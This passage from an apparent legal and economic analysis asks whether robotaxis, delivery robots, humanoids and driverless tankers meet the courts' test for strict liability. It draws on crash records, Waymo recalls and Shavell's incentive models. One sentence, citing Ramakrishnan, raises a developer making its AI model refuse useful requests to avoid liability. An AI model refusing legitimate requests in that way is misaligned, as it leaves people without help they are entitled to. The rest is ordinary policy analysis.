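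### Tesla, Cruise and driverless trucks

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. Attempts to calculate a rate for Tesla anyway show how unreliable such estimates can be.

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says the average Tesla driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crash about four times as often. Fortune also reported that they crash eight times as often, based on NHTSA's estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

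The higher figure is misleading. NHTSA's estimate counts each crash once, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average car is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Human drivers also don't report many minor bumps, while Tesla must report most of them. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, the share IIHS found for other companies, then Tesla had about three such crashes, and human drivers would have had between two and three over the same distance. That share is probably too low for Tesla, because federal rules stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in 2025. The robotaxis could be roughly as safe as human drivers or several times worse, even with monitors on board who may have prevented other crashes.

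The newer Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at about five miles per hour or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. A crash rate cannot be calculated without the miles driven. Deaths involving Autopilot, as in the Benavides case, are counted separately.

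Cruise had 50 crashes in the IIHS data that were serious enough to report to the police. Its worst known incident came on October 2, 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then drove 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). GM closed Cruise in December 2024. One company's good record is weak evidence about another. Chen and Shladover compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in the same city and found a lower crash rate for Waymo and a higher one for Cruise, though on too few miles to be sure of either.

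Driverless trucks have driven much less. Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and announced that autumn that it had passed 100,000 driverless miles. Human truckers usually drive that far without hurting anyone, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the trucks are safe. Even several million miles would be too few to estimate how often they cause deaths.

### Investigations and recalls

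A low average crash rate can hide a mistake that every car in the fleet makes. Waymo's cars had such a problem with school buses, which drivers must stop for while the red lights are flashing. The cars were already programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software treated them as blocking it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations but no collisions. Waymo had installed a fix by November 17.

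The violations continued on January 12, 2026, when an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

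In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

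Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026. In April an empty Waymo detected deep floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo now keeps them off fast roads when flooding is likely while it works on a permanent fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Six did so in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco area on one day in May. Waymo stopped freeway trips and resumed them on June 25 after updating the software.

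These flaws are a poor guide to residual risk, because Waymo could reduce them once it knew about them. A collision in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, may be a better one. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo traveling at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Someone could still argue that the car should have been going slower, because a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only 40 feet earlier. Both federal agencies opened investigations.

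NHTSA is also considering whether to investigate Tesla after a petition alleged that its robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no reported crashes.

### Delivery robots, factory robots and humanoids

Nobody can give an injury rate for sidewalk delivery robots, because they generally fall outside the federal crash-reporting rules for motor vehicles and the companies do not publish complete records of injuries and miles. The public evidence consists mostly of individual cases such as Trudy Perez's. Delivery counts help a little. Even if the Avride robots at Ohio State had injured nobody in their 235,000 deliveries, the true rate could still be as high as 13 injuries per million deliveries.

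Records of deaths and injuries from factory robots go back further, but nobody tracks how many hours people spend near robots, so the records cannot show whether an hour beside a robot is more dangerous than an hour beside any other machine. Larry Layne, a researcher at the federal workplace safety institute NIOSH, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In about four fifths of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen later found 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, in federal reports of severe workplace injuries from 2015 to 2022. These reports cover only the worst injuries, such as amputations, and leave out many states.

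Humanoid robots have hardly any public safety record. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Unlike factory arms bolted to the floor, two-legged robots can fall over when their power is cut, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

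## Do autonomous vehicles and robots meet the courts' test?

Operating most autonomous machines would probably not count as abnormally dangerous under the courts' test, though operating a driverless gasoline tanker might in some states. General web searches found no American ruling on whether operating a driverless car or a robot is abnormally dangerous, although an unpublished one may exist. Plaintiffs may not be asking for one. Jenifer Hanki's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), filed against Waymo and Alphabet in San Francisco in June, lists claims for battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, negligence and strict product liability, but does not claim that driverless taxis are abnormally dangerous.

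A judge applying either the Third Restatement's two conditions or the Second's six factors would first have to decide how to measure the risk and how to describe the activity.

### Risky compared with what?

Both Restatements' tests concern how much danger an activity creates, and neither calls for comparing it with the alternatives. A blasting company would not normally escape strict liability by showing that excavators would have hurt more people. In practice, though, judges do compare, as the Washington court did with flying and driving. A robotaxi company would want the judge to compare its cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so a strict liability claim would fail on that comparison. Even though the tests don't require it, the comparison is a useful check, because a judge who applied the stricter rule to the safer machine would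 need some reason other than danger.

If the judge considers the danger by itself, the result depends on whether the judge measures it over one person's driving or the whole fleet's. Waymo's vehicles had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about one every 1.5 million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take more than a century to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now covers it about every three days, so injuries are nearly certain for the company.

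The rate per mile is probably the fairer measure. Simons cites a Third Restatement comment on intent, according to which a company may know it will hurt someone simply because it operates so widely, and this does not make the activity wrongful. If scale alone counted, a careful company with 10,000 cars could be abnormally dangerous while a reckless one with ten was not.

The judge also has to leave out the crashes that reasonable care would have prevented. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, measures the risk that remains after the care courts demand in practice, which is less than an all-knowing judge would demand. For example, a software update led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. An all-knowing judge might say that the right test would have caught the error, but a real court might find that Waymo had tested reasonably, and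 the danger would then count as residual risk. Shavell's measure therefore gives a higher figure for machines whose faults are hard to find in advance.

Even so, a robotaxi's residual risk is probably lower than that of ordinary driving. It is less clear whether ordinary driving is highly risky, because courts exempt it as a common activity and rarely need to decide. Simons thinks judges too readily assume that careful driving removes the danger. If he is right, a robotaxi could be much safer than a human driver and still pose a highly significant risk, and a strict liability claim would then depend on whether robotaxis are in common usage.

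### Driving or driverless driving?

An early analysis by Wittenberg treats the activity as driving, which is common, and assumes that an automated car's risks will not differ much from those of an ordinary one. A plaintiff would argue that the activity is running cars with nobody at the wheel, which is much less common. Waymo's largest recall in 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles, fewer than one in 60,000 of those registered in the United States.

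Whether "driving" or "running cars without drivers" is the better description depends on why the law exempts common activities. One of the drafters' reasons is that the public tends to accept familiar risks and fear new ones. Being hit by a car is a familiar risk whoever is driving, but driverless cars make some new mistakes. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over to the curb with a pedestrian pinned underneath, which few attentive drivers would do. "Running cars without drivers" is also a fair description because it covers what the company chose to do before anything went wrong. Still, the judges in *Crosby* considered aviation as a whole and refused to treat test flights separately, so many courts would probably choose "driving".

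If a court accepts the narrower description, it must decide whether common usage means many operators or many people affected. In *Langan v. Valicopters, Inc* (1977), pesticide from a helicopter spraying a farm in Washington's Yakima Valley settled on the neighbors' organic vegetables. The neighbors lost their organic certification, and a jury awarded them $5,500. The Washington Supreme Court accepted that crop dusting was prevalent in much of the valley, but held that it was not in common usage because relatively few people did it, using about 287 aircraft. By that reasoning, robotaxis would not be in common usage even if three companies carried half of a city's passengers.

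The Third Restatement defines common activities more broadly. An activity is common if a large fraction of the community carries it on, or if it is pervasive there. Supplying electricity qualifies even when a single company does it, because the company's wires reach most homes and so most people have a connection to the activity. By this definition, robotaxis would become common once most residents rode in them.

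Simons finds the idea of a connection too elastic, since people living beside a blasting site could also be said to have one. He suggests that electricity customers differ because they benefit. If so, the exemption should be weaker against someone like Perez, who was parking cars, than against the students who ordered lunch. The size of the community also matters, because delivery robots may be pervasive on the Ohio State campus, where 125 of them work, but rare a few miles away.

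Shavell would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He finds no such requirement in any other country's law and argues that the First Restatement's advisers invented it. His main objection is that being common does not make an activity safer. Suppose that keeping poisonous snakes is as dangerous to an owner's neighbors as driving is to cyclists. Exempting the few snake owners from strict liability would do less harm than exempting millions of drivers, yet American law exempts the drivers. Without the requirement, a judge would consider only how dangerous robotaxis are, and would have to do the same for human-driven cars, which killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015.

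### Does a fleet share the risk?

The drafters exempted driving mainly because drivers endanger one another. A robotaxi company cannot be physically injured, and a pedestrian can do little more than minor damage to its cars. Simons describes a risk as nonreciprocal when it is out of proportion to the risk that the victim's own activity creates, so whether a robotaxi's risk is nonreciprocal depends on the victim.

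A pedestrian or cyclist has the best argument for strict liability. A human driver who collides with a robotaxi has a weak one, because human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo and expose the robotaxi's passengers to that risk. A robotaxi passenger could not claim strict liability even if it applied to robotaxis, because the Third Restatement denies it to people who approach the activity to benefit from it.

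The pedestrian's argument has limits too. As Simons notes, ordinary driving also imposes a one-sided risk on people who never drive, and courts still apply negligence to it. A company that sends out delivery vans faces no physical risk either, although its drivers do. Reciprocity therefore distinguishes fleets from private motorists better than it distinguishes driverless fleets from other fleets. A robotaxi company could add that many pedestrians ride in its cars on other days, so over a year most people both face the risk and benefit from it.

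Reciprocity is only one of the reasons for the common usage rule. A pedestrian could cite reciprocity to persuade a judge to define common usage narrowly, but could not win just by proving that the risk is one-sided.

### Is unpredictability enough?

Henson's argument from unpredictability fits badly with the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. She herself accepts that there is no adequate reason to hold people strictly liable if they neither knew nor should have known that their conduct was harmful.

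*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (Rachum-Twaig, 2020) offers a partial way around this by separating the cause of an accident from the type of harm. Even if nobody can explain why a driverless car ran a red light, anyone can foresee that a car might do so and hurt someone. The harm is then foreseeable, but the claim loses most of what made it special, because it now rests on the danger of a collision, which a judge can estimate from crash records.

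Unpredictable behavior is not necessarily dangerous. A robot vacuum cleaner may take a route nobody could have predicted and hurt no one. People can be unpredictable too. Simons cites a California case in which an appeals court declined to impose strict liability on a driver who had taken reasonable care to control epileptic seizures.

*Langan* is probably the best precedent for Henson's side, because the court relied on evidence that nobody could predict where the spray would drift. But everyone knew that drifting pesticide could ruin a neighbor's crops, and the court found that all six factors favored strict liability. Unpredictability alone would satisfy at most one of those factors, the inability to remove the risk by taking care.

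Rachum-Twaig reaches much the same conclusion about robots that run on AI. They will probably cause less harm than machines that people operate, they will become common, and they are valuable. Their unavoidable risk is the only factor that clearly favors strict liability, though the place where they are used sometimes does too, as when AI equipment treats a patient without human supervision. A plaintiff would also struggle to prove the size of a risk that nobody can foresee.

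Rachum-Twaig would have courts presume negligence if a company failed to monitor its robots, build in an emergency brake, or keep supporting and patching the software. If the company had done all of this, the victim would have to prove negligence in the usual way. This is more generous to companies than strict liability, but it would give victims specific failures to look for.

### Robots as animals

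In 1907, lawyers in Georgia compared cars to ferocious animals, an argument that would be stronger against a machine that moves by itself. The keeper of a bear is strictly liable if it mauls someone, even if the bear is tame and the keeper took every precaution. The victim does not have to show that keeping a bear meets the test for abnormally dangerous activities. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog tends to bite, though about half the states have dropped that condition by statute.

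The dog rule suits robots better than the bear rule does. A fleet usually shares the same software, so if one robot backs into a pedestrian, the company has reason to suspect that every robot it runs could do the same. Under the dog rule, it would then be liable for any later injuries of that kind, however carefully it supervised the fleet. Perez's lawyers would therefore look for earlier reports of Starship robots reversing into people.

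Strict liability would also be limited, sensibly, to the kind of harm that makes the machine dangerous. A bear's keeper, for example, is not strictly liable to a motorist who runs into the bear while it is asleep on the road. Likewise, a cyclist who rode into a broken-down delivery robot at night would have to prove negligence.

The analogy is weak because a company can rewrite its robots' software, and an owner has no comparable way to change a dog. A company that knows its robots reverse into people can correct the fault or take them off the street, and doing neither would probably be negligent already. The dog rule would add most in the weeks when engineers were working on a fix and the robots were still running under close supervision. Someone hurt by a robot can also bring a defect claim against its maker, which isn't possible with a dog. And the drafters justify strict liability for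 wild animals partly by its long history, which gives a judge little reason to extend it to a new machine.

### Results for five machines

The table shows how each machine would probably fare, with "yes" meaning that the point favors strict liability. Judges could reasonably disagree with several of these predictions.

| | Robotaxi | Delivery robot | Household humanoid | Demolition robot | Driverless gasoline tanker |
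|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third Restatement** | | | | | |
| Highly significant risk despite everyone's care | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown | Near the public | Disputed |
| Not in common usage | Disputed | In most places | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Second Restatement** | | | | | |
| Harm is likely | No | Probably not | Unknown | Near the public | Disputed |
| Harm would be serious | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
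| Care cannot remove the risk | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Yes in Washington |
| Uncommon | Disputed | In most places | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Unsuitable place | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Danger outweighs value | No | Probably not | Unclear | No | No |
| **Likely result** | Fails | Fails | Open | Depends on the site | Passes in Washington, doubtful elsewhere |

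The robotaxi fails the test mainly because, judging by its record, the remaining risk appears modest. A company with a much worse record than Waymo's might fare worse under the test, but its victims could probably prove negligence or a defect. The case for strict liability would weaken further as robotaxis spread, since most courts would come to see them as common. Courts' view of aviation changed in a similar way. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Co. of Washington*, the court noted that early writers had thought even the best-built airplane "incapable of complete control", but agreed that flying was no longer abnormally dangerous.

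Delivery robots are slow and light, so most of their collisions should cause minor injuries. Perez's alleged spinal fracture suggests that some are serious, and in *Langan* the loss of a small farm's crops was serious enough. But a plaintiff would struggle to prove that serious injuries are likely, because nobody publishes an injury rate. The plaintiff's best argument would be about place, since a robot is more dangerous on a crowded path outside a garage than on an empty one. If robots filled every campus, they would injure more people, but the claim would be weaker because robots would be in common use. Shavell's criticism of the common usage rule seems especially strong here.

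The humanoid is the hardest to judge because it has almost no safety record. A machine that can break bones and fall on people might well meet the test in its first years, especially in a house with small children. But it is less clear whom a victim would sue. Henson notes that courts look for the danger in an activity and not in a product, although the activity can be making or selling a product. The defendant might therefore be the family that runs the humanoid or the company that made it. To hold the company strictly liable, a plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that making or selling humanoids is itself abnormally dangerous, unless the company also operated the robot remotely or rented it out as a service. People in the household would probably have no strict liability claim, because they chose to live with the robot for its benefits. The Restatement's drafters similarly deny the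 claim to a zoo's visitors but allow it for a neighbor injured by an escaped animal. A dinner guest could probably still claim, because the guest did not come to benefit from the robot.

Widespread use would also weaken the case for strict liability most for humanoid robots. Once many homes had one, a judge could compare them to dogs, which pose modest risks that people impose on each other. By then there would be enough injury data to decide whether the robots' risk was high.

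Henderson contrasts an AI treadmill with an AI demolition robot. The treadmill mainly endangers the person who steps onto it, so a strict liability claim would fail under either Restatement. The demolition robot could drop a wall on a passer-by, but if the firm can close off the site, reasonable care removes most of the danger to the public, and workers' compensation usually covers the crew. The claim is therefore strongest where a robot works beside a street that cannot be closed. Even there, precedent would be an obstacle, since courts usually apply negligence to cranes and one court classed a pavement breaker mounted on a backhoe as common. If the robot set off explosives, the firm would be strictly liable for the blasting anyway.

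Wider use would matter less for the demolition robot than for the others, because few firms knock down buildings. Under *Langan*, the activity might stay uncommon indefinitely. Better evidence about how well fences and automatic stops protect passers-by would probably make more difference.

The driverless tanker has the best chance of meeting the test because of its cargo. Most of Justice Hale's reasons in *Siegler*, such as hidden flaws in the metal, would apply just as well to a tanker without a driver. His argument about lost evidence would be weaker if the truck sent its data to the company before the fire, as the Tesla in Key Largo did after its crash. Under the Third Restatement, a judge would also assume that other drivers were careful, so hidden flaws would be the main remaining reason for strict liability.

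Outside Washington the plaintiff would face more resistance. A federal court in Rhode Island decided in 2000 that carrying chemicals on major highways was common usage. A claim over unloading may be more likely to succeed, since an Arkansas court held in 1978 that pumping propane from a truck into a storage tank was abnormally dangerous. In any state, the claim would cover a fire or explosion but not an ordinary collision. Replacing every human-driven tanker with a driverless one would probably change these results very little, because judges already disagree about strict liability for hauling gasoline with a human driver.

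## Would strict liability make companies invest more in safety?

Most autonomous machines probably wouldn't count as abnormally dangerous under the courts' test, so strict liability for them would have to come mainly from legislatures. In the standard economic analysis, companies take the same everyday precautions under strict liability as under negligence, as long as courts judge those precautions correctly. Strict liability does more than negligence to limit how much a company uses a dangerous machine, and it rewards safety research that courts don't yet require.

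### Spending on precautions

In the standard model, from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), a company chooses a care level, which is how much it spends on precautions each time it carries out an activity. Each extra dollar reduces the expected harm, but by less than the one before. If x is the spending and l(x) is the expected harm that remains, the best care level for society minimizes x + l(x). The company minimizes x plus whatever part of l(x) it has to pay for.

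Suppose a robotaxi company can choose among three safety packages. The figures are invented, and all of them are per million miles.

| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $65,000 | $20,000 | $85,000 | $65,000 |

Under strict liability the company pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so it chooses the $30,000 package. Under negligence, a court considers which precautions are worth their cost. The $30,000 package prevents $60,000 of harm, so a reasonable company would buy it. The $65,000 package costs another $35,000 and prevents only another $20,000 of harm, so a reasonable company would not. A company with the $30,000 package therefore owes its victims nothing, while one that takes no precautions pays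 for $100,000 of harm. It again chooses the $30,000 package. (In practice a careless company usually pays only for the accidents that proper care would have prevented. Here they come to $60,000, which is still twice the price of the package.)

This depends on courts setting the right standard. If they wrongly required the $65,000 package, and nobody could tell which accidents it would have prevented, the company would buy it, because the cheaper package would cost $70,000 including compensation for the remaining harm. If courts instead accepted the custom of an industry that took no precautions, the company would take none. Logue's 2019 article for the Cato Institute warns that carmakers may spend too much on features that impress a jury, or too little because industry custom lags behind. Strict liability avoids both problems because courts don't have to set a standard.

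Strict liability and negligence both give companies less reason to invest in safety when awards fall well short of the harm. Logue would probably limit compensation to economic losses, but his article mentions estimates that pain and suffering from car crashes costs more than twice as much. Under that limit, victims would recover less than a third of their total harm. If the robotaxi company paid a third, strict liability would cost it about $33,000 with no precautions and $43,000 with the $30,000 package, so it would take no precautions. It would take none under negligence either, because the package would save it only $20,000 in awards. A legislature that made claims easier but capped awards could therefore make companies less careful, unless regulators made up the difference.

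### How much the fleet drives

A company's activity level is how much of an activity it does, such as how many miles its fleet drives. Suppose each million miles is worth $60,000 to the robotaxi company before it pays for precautions or injuries. Under negligence, it buys the $30,000 package, owes its victims nothing and gains $30,000. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining $40,000 of harm and loses $10,000, so it stops driving. If nobody else gains from those miles, stopping is the right result, because they are worth $60,000 and cost $70,000.

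Most real companies would not shut down over this. The remaining harm comes to four cents a mile, and if riders would pay just over one cent more, the company would keep operating. Shavell also gives the example of taxis. When careful drivers owe pedestrians nothing, fares don't cover the pedestrians' losses, so people take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares, so people take fewer rides.

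If passengers know how dangerous a taxi service is, they count the risk as part of the price, and Shavell finds that negligence and strict liability then both work. If they underestimate the risk, they take too many rides under negligence but not under strict liability, where the fare includes the cost of compensating them. Pedestrians don't buy rides, so only liability makes the company take account of their losses.

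Courts could in theory find a company negligent because its fleet drives too much. Shavell thinks they don't consider this because they would have to know how many miles each person or company ought to drive. Ramakrishnan replies that the line between care and activity is less sharp than economists suggest. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows to be too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that a company was careless to launch its robotaxis in a city before they were ready. But Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier. Negligence law can therefore probably cover the decision to launch a fleet, but not the decision to run it for ten million miles instead of nine million.

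### When the fleet replaces human drivers

The example so far assumes that the fleet's miles benefit nobody except the company and its riders. Suppose instead that they replace a million miles driven by careful humans, who still cause $40,000 of injuries. The victims get no compensation, because nobody was negligent. The fleet's miles are worth $60,000, cost $70,000, and prevent that $40,000 of harm, so society gains $30,000.

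| Rule for the fleet | Rule for human drivers | Company's gain or loss | Does the fleet drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Negligence | Gains $30,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | Negligence | Loses $10,000 | No |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | Gains $30,000 | Yes |

If strict liability applies only to the fleet, the company still loses $10,000 and stops, although society would be better off if it kept driving. It loses money because human drivers face a laxer rule. If they also had to pay for the harm they cause while driving carefully, driving would cost them $40,000 more, and they would pay up to that much more to ride in a robotaxi. The company could then earn up to $100,000 from the fleet's miles, enough to cover its $70,000 of costs.

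A negligence rule for both the company and human drivers gives the right result in this example, but only because the human drivers cause enough harm. With these figures, the fleet should drive only if it removes more than $10,000 of uncompensated harm. Under negligence, the company would still run the fleet if it replaced drivers whose victims bore only $5,000, and society would lose $5,000.

Judging by Waymo's record, a good fleet could pass that threshold. In Waymo's comparison, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If harm fell by the same proportion, a fleet that caused $40,000 of harm would replace human drivers who would have caused about $220,000. Negligent drivers and their insurers would have paid for much of that, but even if victims bore only a fifth of it, the fleet would prevent about $44,000 of uncompensated harm.

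One solution is to apply strict liability to both human-driven and driverless cars, as Logue proposed in 2019. A driverless car that crashed less would then cost its maker less in claims, which would act as a subsidy for safer vehicles.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a company bear all the costs of an activity even when other people receive part of the benefit. For example, the developer of a general-purpose AI model might make it refuse useful requests if the developer had to pay for every misuse. Ramakrishnan also thinks companies have probably taken some useful products, such as vaccines, off the market because they could not cope with the liability.

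In 2018, Shavell responded to this kind of objection by arguing that the government should keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. In the example, a subsidy of $40,000 per million miles would restore the right result. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could work out the right amount even for cars. He adds that a general subsidy would leave a developer with the same reason to suppress any particular useful behavior that might lead to a claim.

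His second point is weaker for robotaxis, because a government can count miles more easily than it can measure a chatbot's benefits. But some miles are worth more than others. A late-night ride home from a bar may replace a drunk driver, while a midday ride may replace a bus trip. If both earned the same subsidy and night driving led to more claims, the company would have reason to cut night service, even though those rides might prevent the most injuries.

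### Research that no court requires

Strict liability can also encourage companies to develop new precautions. Suppose research costing $15,000 per million miles would cut the remaining harm from $40,000 to $10,000, but no court yet requires it. Under strict liability, the research would lower the company's total cost from $70,000 to $55,000, so the company would do it. Under negligence, a company that has adopted the $30,000 package already owes nothing for the remaining harm, so the research would only raise its costs to $45,000. Shavell noted in 1980 that if the legal standard of care leaves out the scale of a firm's safety research, the firm will probably do too little of it.

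The $15,000 cost would shrink as the fleet grew, because a company pays for most software research once and can then use the result in every car. If the research cost $1.5 million in total and saved $30,000 per million miles, it would pay for itself after 50 million miles. Waymo drove nearly twice that in the first half of 2026, but a startup with a few dozen delivery robots might not do the research under either rule.

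A rising standard of care could have the same effect as strict liability if the company expected courts to require the research soon. Once they did, a company that had skipped the research would pay for at least the $30,000 of harm that it could have prevented. Its total cost would be at least $60,000, compared with $45,000 if it had done the research. Abbott's "reasonable computer" standard, which requires a machine to drive as well as other machines, might work this way once a rival had shown that the improvement was possible.

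A negligence rule can discourage companies from being the first to research a safety improvement. If no company does the research, a court may never learn that it would have worked, and a company that does it raises the standard it will have to meet itself. Some would do it anyway to attract riders or to force their rivals to catch up. The rising standard would work best in an industry with several competitors whose safety records courts could compare. It would work less well for household humanoid robots if one company was years ahead of the others.

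Koopman and Widen's driver standard, under which the company pays whenever its software drives worse than an attentive person, would only partly reward the research. If half of the remaining $40,000 of harm came from mistakes an attentive person would not make, and the research reduced every kind of accident equally, it would cut the company's payments from $20,000 to $5,000. The $15,000 saved would exactly equal the cost of the research, so the company would do it only if such mistakes made up more than half of the harm. As the software improved, a smaller share of its accidents would involve such mistakes, and the reward for further research would shrink.

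### Pedestrians and other drivers

Pedestrians can prevent some accidents too, so a liability rule has to give them a reason to be careful. If a company had to pay even when someone ran in front of its car on purpose, pedestrians would have less financial reason to take care, although most people already have strong reasons to avoid injury. Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence, under which careless victims recover nothing. Pedestrians then take care to keep their right to compensation, and companies still have a reason to invest in safety because they must pay careful victims.

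Neither rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity. Under strict liability with that defense, pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less, and under negligence, companies have no financial reason to drive less. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the victim's losses can solve this, because each side would have to bear the full loss to choose the right amount, and they can't both do so.

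The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Shavell observes that courts tend to impose strict liability when the dangerous activity is distinctive and the victims are just going about their lives. Delivery robots fit this description well. Few people would want students to walk less around campus so that robots could make more deliveries, and a company can easily change a robot's route. The argument is weaker for a robotaxi that collides with a human driver, because driving is also a dangerous activity.

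Human drivers may also become less careful around safer machines. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models this with linked games. Human drivers choose how carefully to drive in response to one another, a carmaker designs its driverless cars knowing how drivers will react, and a lawmaker divides liability knowing how everyone else will behave. In the simulations, human drivers could become careless if they thought the roads had become safer, and a well-designed division of liability improved the outcome. The simulations rely on numerical examples, so they cannot show how large the effect would be on real roads.

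A legislature that imposed strict liability on robotaxi companies would still have good reason to reduce payments to careless drivers. If Waymo had to fully compensate every driver who ran into one of its cars while looking at a phone, some drivers would have less reason to put the phone away. But full payment would also give Waymo more reason to stop its cars from braking unexpectedly. Reducing a careless driver's payment in proportion to their fault, as many states already do in negligence cases, would preserve some of both incentives.

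### Crashes between driverless cars

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020), Shavell finds that strict liability for carmakers may not improve safety. The paper assumes that every car drives itself, every accident involves two cars, and each side loses the same amount. It also assumes that carmakers compete and that buyers know how safe each car is.

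Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. With no liability, each owner bears their own $25,000 loss. Under strict liability, each carmaker pays the other car's owner $25,000 and recovers the money from its own customers through a fee per mile. Each owner receives $25,000 but pays the same amount in fees, so safety is worth the same to a buyer under both rules.

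Shavell then considers a safety feature that costs $1,000 and prevents 0.025 accidents. It saves society $1,250, so buyers should have it. But it saves the buyer only $625, with or without strict liability, so the buyer won't pay for it and the carmaker will have no reason to add it.

His solution is strict liability with the damages paid to the state. Each owner would then bear their own $25,000 loss and, through the mileage fee, the $25,000 that their carmaker pays the government. Because both owners would face the full $50,000 cost, they would choose the safety feature. Carmakers would also have a reason to make improvements that courts can hardly assess, such as sensors that detect black ice. Large fleet operators would have a reason to consider routes and weather.

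A negligence rule works better than ordinary strict liability in this model. If carmakers pay the other car's owner only when their own car is not safe enough, they will make it safe enough, although people will generally still not drive the right number of miles. If Shavell's assumptions hold, we should therefore not expect ordinary strict liability to make driverless cars safer in collisions with one another.

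However, these assumptions are far from current conditions. Buyers may not know how safe a car is, which leaves carmakers with little market incentive to improve it. Most robotaxi accidents also involve people or human-driven vehicles. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the company's own loss is small, and ordinary strict liability makes the company pay for nearly all of the harm. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence may give fairly good incentives in such accidents.

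Paying the state would also leave victims to rely on their own insurance. Shavell considers this cheaper than compensation through the courts, but it would be hard on someone like Trudy Perez if her insurance didn't cover the full cost of her injury. The people in a crash would also have a reason to hide it, since reporting it would only cost them money. Shavell would require reports from the cars' electronic records, so the idea is more practical for driverless cars than for bicycles.

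### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. It applies to robots that a person still controls to some extent, even if only by maintaining them or responding to their warnings. A negligent operator pays the victim, and a negligent victim gets no compensation. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect.

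Their model adds research to the choices in Shavell's 1980 model. They write the total cost to society as

(wz / r) × p × L + wx + zy + r

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does nearby, x and y are how careful each of them is, p is a measure of accident risk that falls with their care, L is the loss from an accident, and r is what the manufacturer spends on research. The first term is the expected harm. Research appears underneath because more of it makes accidents less likely, and it appears alone at the end because the manufacturer pays for it once, however much people use the robots.

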